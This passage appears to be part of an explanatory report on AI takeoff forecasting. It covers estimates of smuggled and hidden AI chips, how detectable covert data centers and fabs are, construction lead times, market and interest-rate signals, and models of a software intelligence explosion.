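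Large projects involve many people who might reveal them, but smaller facilities employ fewer people and attract less attention. Informants therefore become scarcer at about the size where the images stop being useful.

Officials can also be unaware of a project that is not especially secret. TweakTown's *Chinese AI companies plan new facility in China* summarises a Bloomberg investigation into plans for data centers in Xinjiang, in western China, with 115,000 Nvidia chips that US rules barred from export there. Bloomberg spoke to more than a dozen people who knew about US government investigations into chip smuggling. None said they had known about the project, and they weren't aware of any smuggling network that could bring 100,000 advanced chips to one place. Nvidia replied that posting a web page asking about restricted products was very different from building and running a data center.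 The case therefore shows a gap in what officials knew about a plan, which is weaker evidence than if they had missed a finished facility.

A detection limit applies to each site separately, not to their combined computing power. A hundred sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents would together have about as much computing power as Stargate Abilene. Spreading out the chips makes it harder to train a single model, because the chips must exchange a great deal of data. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful training run on chips in different places has reached only about 0.1% of the scale of leading models. The same post cites an estimate that training one leading model on ordinary devices would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, far too many to enlist in secret. These obstacles matter less for running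 finished models, since separate copies can work on different research tasks with little contact.

### Counting chips instead of buildings

Chip records could help estimate the maximum size of a hidden cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these chips too, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

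The limit is loose. A site with a million H100s would need about a gigawatt of power, which would make it among the largest in the world. The records are more useful for estimating how much computing power could be scattered among sites too small to find. Even then, a searcher can't locate a chip just by knowing who owns it.

American export controls test how well anyone can track chips when buyers have a strong reason to evade the rules. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025, it added a licence requirement for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central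 figure is about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's. At the top of the range, most of China's AI computing power would be smuggled.

The researchers approached the question from both ends of the trade. Their diversion estimate begins with public allegations about chips that left legitimate supply chains outside China. These come from indictments and news investigations, and add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the total:

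- The US Justice Department accused employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through another company. The researchers count this as about 141,000 H100-equivalents.
- Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's own count found about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 would be about 111,000 H100-equivalents. The estimate allows for the possibility that none of them went to China.

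Courts have yet to rule on most of the allegations, so the researchers reduce the total to allow for false or exaggerated ones. They then make the most important adjustment, scaling the total up to include undetected smuggling. If investigators catch a quarter of the trade, the true amount is four times what they have found, and if they catch a tenth, it is ten times. The researchers' median estimate of the detection rate is 25%, with a range from 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gives an estimate of about 530,000 smuggled H100-equivalents.

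The resale estimate starts with the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. In 2024, reporters for the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors, and reporters for the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips. One seller said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. The researchers multiply a range for the number of sellers by a range for the number of chips each sells per year (about 200 to 12,000). They also add an allowance for buyers who import chips without a middleman, which brings the estimate to about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

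The final figure is an average weighted toward the diversion estimate. The agreement between the two methods gives it some support, but they are not fully independent, since both rely on what journalists and prosecutors happened to find and several cases appear in both. Averaging also narrows the range, so the true uncertainty may be wider than the published range.

An earlier estimate from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) was that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's estimate for the same year is 169,000, but it borrowed much of its resale method from CNAS, so its figure does not independently confirm the earlier one.

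Even the lower end of the range is a serious problem for anyone trying to account for every chip. A manufacturer knows its first customer, but its records may be wrong after a resale. Large orders attract attention. One worth $120 million triggered a compulsory inspection by Nvidia staff, but Epoch AI lists its 2,400 chips among those that smugglers diverted. The public may also learn of suspected smuggling late. In the Supermicro case, American officials put shipments to the intermediary on hold long before the allegations became public.

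Trade and procurement records reveal much less of the trade in restricted chips than indictments do. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, less than 1% of the sum in the Supermicro indictment. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about half a year.

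Many smuggled chips may be not in hidden buildings but in data centers that are visible in satellite images, which don't show whether the chips inside arrived legally. Searchers can therefore know about a site but misjudge its computing power, or know that chips are missing but not where they are.

### How much could a secret national project obtain?

A government that planned ahead could do more than a network of smugglers. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, describes how the United States and China might agree to slow AI development and monitor each other's data centers. The group's recommended course, Plan A, depends on neither side being able to hide much computing power.

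Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how the two countries would look for existing chips. Most are in enormous data centers, which are hard to hide, and the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would help trace the others. The AI Futures Project expects these methods to locate 98.5% of the chips. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the project's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, estimates that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centers that countries could declare.

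The project's supplement on covert projects considers a Chinese effort that starts to divert chips a year before the agreement. If both governments act competently, it estimates an 80% chance that China could obtain 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median estimate, which doesn't account for the chance of discovery, is 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The untraced 1.5% of chips is close to the pessimistic end of the range.

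A small percentage can still be a lot of computing power. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the median secret project would have nearly as much as the best-equipped developer had then. This worries the AI Futures Project less than it might, because the group compares the secret project with its rivals at the time. In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has some 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses about half of them for AI research. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group calculates that a project with the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. This is reassuring only if the secret project doesn't find or copy much better software.

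The smuggling estimate gives some reason to doubt the 98.5%. Smugglers appear to have moved 3% of the world's AI computing power into China while the United States was trying to prevent it, which is twice the share that the AI Futures Project expects to go untraced. The comparison is imperfect because American investigators couldn't inspect Chinese data centers, but under Plan A they could. China would also declare many of the smuggled chips if it joined the agreement in good faith, but otherwise those chips would be among the hardest to trace.

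In the discussion of the scenario, one of its authors argued that 100,000 hidden chips would bring little advantage under Plan A, where everyone else would have far more, but might bring a real advantage in a world that had dismantled its chip industry. A commenter who favoured dismantling it was less worried and guessed, without any calculation, that spies would have a more than 70% chance of discovering a covert project in such a world.

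### Why chip factories are harder to hide

A secret project could put racks of chips in ordinary buildings, but it would need a supply of new chips to keep growing. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a factory for leading AI chips is currently too large and complex for anyone to build in secret, and they expect this to remain true for several years.

The suppliers would also notice. TSMC makes almost all the world's most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, and only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. A government building a secret chip factory would have to obtain these machines without ASML or its customers noticing, or develop its own.

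Less advanced chip factories would be easier to hide, and they could become a concern if dangerous AI needed fewer or weaker chips. But Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a chip factory would still be larger and easier to find than the data centers its chips could fill. Inspectors would probably lose track of small data centers long before they lost track of chip factories.

Finding the fabs wouldn't stop smuggling, since the Nvidia chips smuggled into China came from factories whose locations are well known. Inspectors would also have to track the chips after they left the factory, through packaging and installation. If they could do that, a secret project would have to rely on the chips it already had. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's scenario estimated that most chips break after about five years of use.

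## How much warning would construction give?

Meta's Prometheus site began in 2017 as an ordinary data center. In early 2025 the company turned it into a site for leading AI models, and its power was due to rise from 319 MW to more than 1,360 MW by late 2026, according to GlobeSt, a property news site that drew on Epoch AI's data. Someone watching from the start would have seen construction nine years before the expansion was due, but would have had less than two years' warning that the site was for leading AI models. The amount of warning therefore depends on when outsiders can tell what a site is for, as well as on how long it takes to build.

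### How long the building takes

According to GlobeSt, the fastest large AI data centers take just over a year from first site work to operation, and the slowest take about 3.6 years. Most of the other figures in the table come from Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. The range for a new fab also draws on remarks that C. C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, made to investors in 2026, which SemiWiki published. He said that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output, with "no shortcuts".

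| Project | Usual time until it operates | What outsiders could see first |
|---|---|---|
| Large data center | Just over 1 year to 3.6 years | Land clearing, permits |
| Large power plant | 2 to 3 years (historically 2 to 6) | Permits, site work |
| Major upgrade of an existing fab | About 2 years | Little from above, though suppliers receive orders |
| New leading-edge fab | 3 to 5 years | Company plans, permits, site work |

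Outsiders who notice the first site work get nearly the full build time as warning. Low-resolution satellite images arrive about every three days, clouds permitting, so a known site rarely goes unobserved for long. People who notice late still get some warning. When Epoch AI has no better evidence, it assumes that a data center starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished. The last stage takes longer for fabs. By October 2026, TSMC had finished building its second Arizona fab and was installing equipment, but it didn't expect volume production until the third quarter of 2027.

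Anyone who relies on company announcements may get much less notice. In the same month, TSMC announced another fab in Tainan, Taiwan, with production planned for the first half of 2028, as Zhang reported in *台积电法说会* (2026), an account of the company's earnings call. That is 15 to 20 months after the announcement, well short of Wei's figure for building a fab, perhaps because some of the work had already begun.

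Larger expansions give more warning. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in the compute a developer wants adds about a year to the lead time, because the developer runs out of quick options. It can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately and buy tens of thousands within about six months. Hundreds of thousands usually require a new data center, and tens of millions could require new fabs. A company can therefore add a lot of compute without any construction that outsiders would connect with it.

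Projects also get cancelled. GlobeSt mentions "phantom" data centers, whose developers ask utilities for power without firm plans to build. Plans may change even after construction starts. OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at Abilene, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. An observer who treated every application as a future data center would overestimate how much computing power was coming.

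### Would AI shorten the build times?

Humans can already build much faster than usual in a hurry. The first Colossus data center took 122 days to build, when Epoch AI would have expected one to two years. Its owner brought in temporary gas turbines instead of waiting for a power plant. Epoch AI thinks robots might speed up construction and AI might improve project designs, but calls both ideas very speculative. It doubts that lead times will shrink enough to prevent a slowdown in the growth of compute.

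Forethought is more open to drastic change. It points out that fruit flies can double their numbers, and so their total brain computing power, in days, which shows that physics allows computing matter to copy itself that quickly. It acknowledges that a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software and that general-purpose chips might take longer to make. The example sets a loose upper bound on speed but gives no reason to expect chip factories to approach it soon.

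The order of events matters more here than the upper bound. AI can't shorten a construction project until it is capable enough, and the first robots have to be made in factories that people built. If progress depends mainly on the physical loops from the beginning, the early rounds will run at roughly today's pace. But even the first round might be fast if AI has already improved enormously through software, and outsiders would then get less warning.

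Politics can also make projects take longer. Lordstown, Ohio, where OpenAI has a site, has banned future data centers. After the US midterm elections in November 2026, analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put around 30% of the US data center capacity expected in 2028 at risk.

### Which would come first, the buildings or the capabilities?

Forethought describes three scenarios that it finds fairly plausible.

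In the gradual scenario, neither better software nor better chip design is enough to make progress accelerate. A full-stack takeoff starts at about the pace of progress from 2020 to 2024, because building things takes time, and becomes extremely fast only later. Construction would give years of warning, because each large gain in capability would need fabs and power plants that outsiders could see. But outsiders would find it hard to recognise the early years as the start of a takeoff, because they would look like a continuation of the boom.

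In the bumpy scenario, software progress takes off rapidly, then slows after effective compute has grown about a thousandfold, roughly another jump like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Construction would give no warning of this jump. The chip loops would start slowly after the software gains ran out, so construction would give warning of the second jump, and governments that had noticed the first would have time to prepare.

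In the rapid scenario, software improves by six orders of magnitude or more within months. The resulting AI then shortens the delays in chip design and production, so the physical loops start before software progress has noticeably slowed. The takeoff would cause a wave of strange new factories, so anyone waiting for the factories as a warning would learn of the jump in capabilities only after it had happened.

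Forethought doesn't assign probabilities to the three cases. It does estimate a roughly 50% chance that the software loop can sustain acceleration by itself. That is not the probability of a large software takeoff, but it is high enough that a government would be unwise to plan only for the gradual case.

### Why spending is a weak sign

Companies would build data centers before a takeoff, but they also build them because customers want more AI than existing sites can supply, or because investors are too optimistic. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said he expects an "overbuild". *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI* focuses on another motive, a race to secure a share of the income that advanced AI might bring. Such a race would raise investment even if the technology never arrived.

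Suppliers also have trouble telling these motives apart. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC very nervous about AI bubble concerns despite another record-setting quarter* reports that Wei, asked whether demand for AI was real, said he was "also very nervous about it" because TSMC was about to invest $52 billion to $56 billion. By October the company had raised the plan to between $60 billion and $64 billion. It had also sent a team to the United States to check on power supplies and the progress of data centers, much as an outside researcher would.

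Bayes' rule shows how much a sign like this should change an observer's mind. Suppose the observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a takeoff is beginning, which is odds of 1 to 9. After seeing the sign, the observer multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the sign is if a takeoff is beginning than if it isn't.

- Evidence that is 1.5 times likelier under a takeoff changes the odds to 1.5 to 9, a probability of 14%.
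- Evidence that is ten times likelier changes them to 10 to 9, a probability of 53%.

The ratio of 1.5 is an illustration, but the ratio for record spending is probably close to it, because an ordinary boom would also produce record spending. It would take six independent signs with that ratio to match a single sign with a ratio of ten. Spending, chip orders, power contracts and share prices are far from independent, because they all rise when people expect AI to make money.

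A sign with a ratio near ten would have to be something people could hardly produce without very capable machines. Chip output is a good candidate. Park reported in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* (2026) that TSMC's production capacity has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year. At 5% to 9% a year, capacity takes 8 to 14 years to double. The company now has nearly 25 construction projects under way, so growth may well exceed that range without help from robots. But if the world's leading-edge capacity doubled within a year and then doubled again, human labor alone would be a poor explanation.

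The measure has to be factory output, such as the number of silicon wafers processed. The computing power of AI chips sold already grows about 2.5-fold a year, partly because each generation of chips is better than the last. The size of single sites is no use either, because people can already increase it quickly. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity in one data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

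Build times could provide similar evidence. If one fab went from bare ground to volume production in a year, exceptional management might explain it, as it did for Colossus. It would be much harder to explain that way if several companies built fabs that fast with few workers on site.

These stronger signs come late, because wafer output can't grow faster than human builders allow until machines are already doing much of the construction. An observer who waits for a likelihood ratio of ten therefore loses most of the lead time. That might be tolerable in the gradual scenario, where years could still remain, but it would not be in the rapid one.

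The absence of a strong sign is also weaker evidence than its presence. Suppose the sign appears in half of all takeoffs, because the rest run on software, and in 5% of cases without a takeoff. An observer who initially puts the chance of a takeoff at 10% would raise it to 53% after seeing the sign, but lower it only to about 6% after not seeing it.

### What the sell-off of autumn 2026 showed

Share prices are the quickest public measure of what investors think about AI, but in the autumn of 2026 they were a misleading sign of AI progress. On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5%, leaving it almost 12% below its October 6 record, and an index of chip makers fell 12%. CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out AI computing power, had lost at least half their value in a month, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion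 from Nasdaq* (2026). Yet the evaluator METR reported the same month that AI capabilities were growing faster.

The two developments don't contradict each other. Investors were worried about rising interest rates, whether smaller companies could keep borrowing, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would delay data centers. These worries weren't about what AI models could do, or even mainly about current demand for chips. Three weeks earlier, while Asian chip shares were falling, TSMC had said it saw no sign of a slowdown and expected supplies to be tighter in 2027.

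One autumn can't establish how share prices would behave in a takeoff, but it does show that they can fall sharply while AI improves quickly. A falling market therefore shouldn't reassure anyone. A rising market would also be a poor warning sign. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, point out that the prospect of rapid growth may raise share prices, while the prospect of extinction would lower them. Even the effect of growth is uncertain, because growth would also raise the interest rates that investors use to discount future profits.

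Market prices are more informative about the physical build-out. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record on November 5, a warning that some planned data centers might open late or never. That is a reason for someone watching construction to expect longer build times.

### Would interest rates give a better warning?

Chow and colleagues argue that long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should be a clearer sign than share prices. People have less reason to save if they expect to become much richer or to die soon, so borrowers would have to offer savers higher rates. In the simplest models, the real rate equals people's impatience, plus the yearly risk of death, plus expected growth multiplied by a number that describes how strongly people prefer steady consumption. If that number is 1 and everyone becomes certain that growth will rise from 2% to 30%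 a year, the real rate rises by 28 percentage points.

A more modest expectation would be easy to miss. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that, within ten years, AI either kills them or makes everything so abundant that money no longer matters. A bond that pays out in ten years is then worth about 10% less to them, which raises its yield by about 1.1 percentage points. On a 30-year bond, the same loss is spread over three times as many years, so the yield rises by less than 0.4 points. Government deficits and central bank decisions can easily move yields that much.

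Real rates have risen. Chow and colleagues first set out the argument in early 2023, when long-term rates were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or the markets were badly wrong. By August 2026, 30-year real yields in the United States were around 3%, close to an 18-year high (Robertson, *Analysis-AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, 2026). But investors attributed this largely to heavy borrowing by governments and by companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, which had issued almost $220 billion of bonds so far that year, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. If borrowing is the cause, high rates are partly an effect of spending on data centers and add little to what the spending figures already show.

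Studies of how interest rates respond to AI news conflict with the simple theory, which predicts that long-term rates rise when people expect general AI sooner. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines American government bond yields before and after 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

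Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, examined why the natural rate has risen by about one percentage point since 2020. The natural rate is the real short-term interest rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. They added up the changes in four estimates of it during the three days around each piece of AI news and found a total fall of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government budgets accounted for about a fifth of the overall rise, and the rest remains unexplained. They caution that the sample is short and the estimates of the natural rate are imprecise.

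Investors may have read the AI model releases as making an extreme outcome less likely. But in some economic models, rates fall even as growth takes off. In one by Caleb Maresca, whose abstract Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the risk-free rate drops to nearly zero. Andrews and Farboodi suggest this could happen because good news about AI may shift wealth toward people who own risky assets, leaving the households that set the price of safe bonds expecting to consume less. Their data can't be used to tell which explanation is right. Because economists disagree about whether a takeoff would raise or lower rates, a change in either direction deserves a likelihood ratio close to 1.

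The November sell-off was a small test of the borrowing explanation. If AI companies' bonds had been pushing up long-term yields, the fear of fewer data centers should have lowered them. The economist Robin Brooks found in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (2026) that the longest-term yields had barely moved, and blamed government deficits for their high level. A single week is weak evidence, especially when other news was moving bonds. Yields had fallen during the October sell-off, when investors bought government debt for safety, and they rose again in November on fears that the central bank would raise rates, according to MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026).

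Even a perfectly efficient bond market could only reflect what investors know or can guess. If a company kept its best model secret, neither its share price nor government bond yields would be likely to reveal it.

### Finished data centers as a stock for the software loop

A data center's construction gives warning only until the data center opens. Outsiders can still estimate how much computing power it holds and add that to the total, but from then on its chips are also available for a software takeoff.

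Epoch AI estimates that customers worldwide had received roughly 15 million H100-equivalents by late 2025, and OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million. If OpenAI's software had become a thousand times more efficient, as in the bumpy scenario, its effective compute would have matched 1.7 billion H100-equivalents running the old software, more than a hundred times the worldwide total. Chip sales growing 2.5-fold a year would take about seven and a half years to increase a thousandfold.

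A slowdown in construction would therefore hold back the physical loops and limit the eventual size of the chip stock. But the pauses that frightened investors in November would mostly affect sites due to open in later years, and a developer that couldn't get new chips would have more reason to look for better software to run on its old ones. Forethought expects developers in a hurry to put software first anyway. Outsiders might then see idle building sites and falling share prices while AI research inside the existing data centers sped up.

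## Could AI research speed up without new hardware?

AI research could speed up inside existing data centers only if software improvements kept leading to more improvements on a nearly fixed stock of chips. Better software lets the same chips do more research, but each further gain takes more work to find.

Forethought illustrates the two effects with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so the same chips can then run two copies. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the first three take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Efficiency would become infinite after eight months if this pattern continued indefinitely, so in practice progress would keep accelerating until something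 else stopped it.

Researchers express the difference as a number, r: how many times software efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the previous one. If AI does all the research, doubling efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers that the chips can run. Therefore:

- Time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

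Each doubling takes 11% less time than the one before if r is 1.2, and 19% more if r is 0.8.

Progress could be fast even with r below 1, because full automation would give research a large initial boost. If this boost cut the first doubling to one month, ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold improvement, would take a little over six months at r = 1.2 and about two years at r = 0.8. At the threefold yearly gain of recent years, the same improvement would take more than six years.

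The formula assumes that twice as many researchers get twice as much done, but large teams often duplicate work. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) therefore multiplies the exponent by a factor with a central value of 0.3, to allow for duplication and limits on experiments. Acceleration still requires r to be above 1, but at r = 1.2 each doubling would take only about 3% less time than the last.

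### Where the estimates of r come from

Forethought's central estimate of 1.2 starts from an Epoch AI study of computer vision. Each time the number of researchers in that field doubled, training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times. Forethought then makes five adjustments.

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also allows more capable AI, not just cheaper AI | 2.8 |
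| Further gains come after the main training run | 4 |
| Compute for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Researchers would have no larger scale of hardware to invent new methods for | 1.7 |
| Improvements will be harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

The result is close to the starting point only because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel out, and some of those adjustments have little evidence behind them. The first, which doubles r, is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments that suggest a factor of 1.7 and studies of human productivity that suggest 2.5. The published range of 0.4 to 3.6 is the central estimate divided and multiplied by three. From that range, Forethought derives about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate after full automation, at least at first. It also estimates about a 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three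 years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

Other methods give similar central figures and equally wide ranges. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares published estimates, which run from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. Tadepalli's own estimate is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. It is based on a comparison of recent growth in software efficiency, about 2.5-fold a year, with growth in the research staff of leading AI companies, about 2.4-fold a year.

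Tadepalli also argues that r covers only half of what matters, because AI must keep learning new kinds of research task as well as doing familiar ones more efficiently. If AI became very efficient at some tasks but could not do others, the humans doing those would slow the whole process. If it learned new tasks without becoming more efficient, the company would have to spread the same chips over more work. Both kinds of progress were fast enough for a software-only takeoff in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, and efficiency was the slower of the two in 80%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of a takeoff, because the simulations only reflect how widely the published evidence varies.

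Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome of these simulations, more than learning all the other inputs together. The estimates Tadepalli combines range from about 9% a year to more than threefold a year. AI companies could narrow this range with data they already have, but outsiders have to infer the rate from published models and prices.

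### Why experiments might hold everything up

These estimates are based on evidence from years when researchers had more and more compute. An AI may need only minutes to propose a new training method, but testing it usually requires training a model. If a company had a thousand times as many AI researchers and no new chips, most of them might be waiting for chips to run their experiments.

In July 2026, METR tested AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and the agents' gains were modest compared with those of human contributors. METR had given the agents continuous access to four servers of H100 chips and thinks the agents used them inefficiently, so this kind of research may need less compute than that share suggests. The newest models may do better than the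 ones METR tested.

Economists have a standard formula for two inputs that can partly replace each other. Applied to AI research, it reads:

- Research output = [a × compute^ρ + (1 − a) × labor^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The weight *a* describes how much compute matters relative to labor, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily one can replace the other. When σ is 0, extra labor is useless without extra compute. When σ is between 0 and 1, extra labor raises output, but only up to a ceiling. When σ is 1 or above, output can keep rising with labor alone.

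The ceiling calculation sets compute, labor and output to 1 today and gives both inputs a weight of one half. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the labor term shrinks toward zero as labor grows. Output therefore approaches a ceiling of (1/2)^(1/ρ), which equals 2^(σ/(1 − σ)). The table shows this ceiling and the output from 900 times as much labor as today. Forethought assumes this much labor at full automation, with each human researcher replaced by 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast.

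| Elasticity (σ) | Output with 900 times the labor | Output with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 3.7 times | 4 times |
| 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 30 times | No ceiling |
| 2 | 240 times | No ceiling |

A modest difference in the elasticity therefore determines whether a research department doubles its output or increases it 32-fold. Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses an elasticity of 0.83 to show how much acceleration the economists' objection allows. An unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress by about 30-fold at most. That limit would rule out endless acceleration, but a government would still have to cope with 30 years of software progress in one year.

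### Why the measurements disagree

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from the behavior of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their data cover 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024. They reasoned that if researchers become more expensive relative to compute and companies respond by buying much more compute per researcher, the two inputs are probably good substitutes.

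In the simplest version of the analysis, the elasticity was 2.58, far above the threshold of 1. Whitfill and Wu then considered that researchers may need experiments nearly as large as the leading models of the day, and the elasticity fell to −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that additional researchers achieve nothing without additional experiments.

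The results conflict because compute became cheaper while experiments near the frontier became more expensive. The price of a single calculation fell sharply compared with wages, and companies bought far more calculations per researcher, which suggests they were substituting compute for researchers' labor. But leading models grew so quickly that the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies kept paying for these experiments anyway, as they would if researchers could not do without them.

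The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute at every company. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, but testing the second version requires observed data on that number. They also estimated many salaries from job advertisements and guessed which chips each company was using. The results are therefore weak evidence for either a hard limit (−0.10) or no limit (2.58).

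The elasticity determines how large r must be for a software-only takeoff. If the elasticity is above 1, r only has to exceed 1. If it is below 1, research output eventually stops growing, so acceleration could continue only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

An elasticity of exactly 1 is the middle case, in which adding labor can increase research output without limit, but r has to be multiplied by labor's share of the research effort. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that AI companies spend about two-thirds of their research money on compute, which leaves about a third for labor. Multiplying by a third brings all their estimates of r below 1, including the one for language models, which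 falls from 1.89 to about 0.6.

Forethought makes a much smaller allowance for the same problem, lowering r from 4 to 3. It reasons that the most important experiments are about as large as the leading models, and that companies could not run more of these in recent years despite having more compute. Software improved anyway. If Forethought had divided its estimate by three at that step, r would have fallen to about 1.3, and the next adjustment alone would have taken it to 0.75. That one change would have turned its central forecast from acceleration to slowing progress.

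Writing for Epoch AI in November 2025, Ho and Whitfill conclude that historical data can't settle the question. Counts of researchers or papers miss ideas borrowed from elsewhere, such as the "residual connections" in language models, which were inspired by work in computer vision. Counting all the relevant research would probably raise r, because university research has grown more slowly than the AI companies. The standard economic model also comes from economies that grow by a few percent a year, and it sets no limit on how much research can happen at once. It therefore implies that a company with enough AI researchers could finish centuries of work in five minutes, even though experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

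One proposed experiment would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measure how much each group discovers. Other tests would examine whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones, and how much software progress comes from better data. But only a few organisations can afford a training run at the frontier, and they might prefer to keep the results private.

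### Does better software depend on more compute?

Compute may limit progress in a second way, because some improvements help only in large models. Tadepalli describes work by Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older kinds of model with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Improvements that depend on scale contributed a factor of about 2,700, and improvements that would have helped at any size contributed a factor of only about 2.6.

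If future improvements follow this pattern, a company that stopped adding chips would soon run out of methods that would help on its existing hardware. But researchers may have found methods suited to larger models because they were looking for them. Compute was growing every year, so they had little reason to search for methods that only helped at a fixed size. Automated researchers confined to existing chips would have a strong reason to look for them, though we can't tell from the historical record how much they would find.

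### Models of the whole loop

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to avoid the question of how compute and labor combine. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill of METR presented this model in July 2026. It asks how much a given improvement in AI adds to the next improvement. The loop sustains its own acceleration if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

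- The return to research, meaning the growth of software efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, which gives a value of 1.
- The extra research effort that a company gets from one more point of AI capability.
- The capability gained from better software. Capability here means the score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points, which gives a value of 6.5.

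Since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is about 1, each additional point would have to make research at least 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the gain has been about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Anthropic staff have reported a fourfold speed-up from using AI. A fourfold speed-up over 16 points is a gain of about 9% per point, compounded. Staff probably overstate the speed-up, so the true gain per point may be smaller, but Cunningham and colleagues expect it to rise as models improve.

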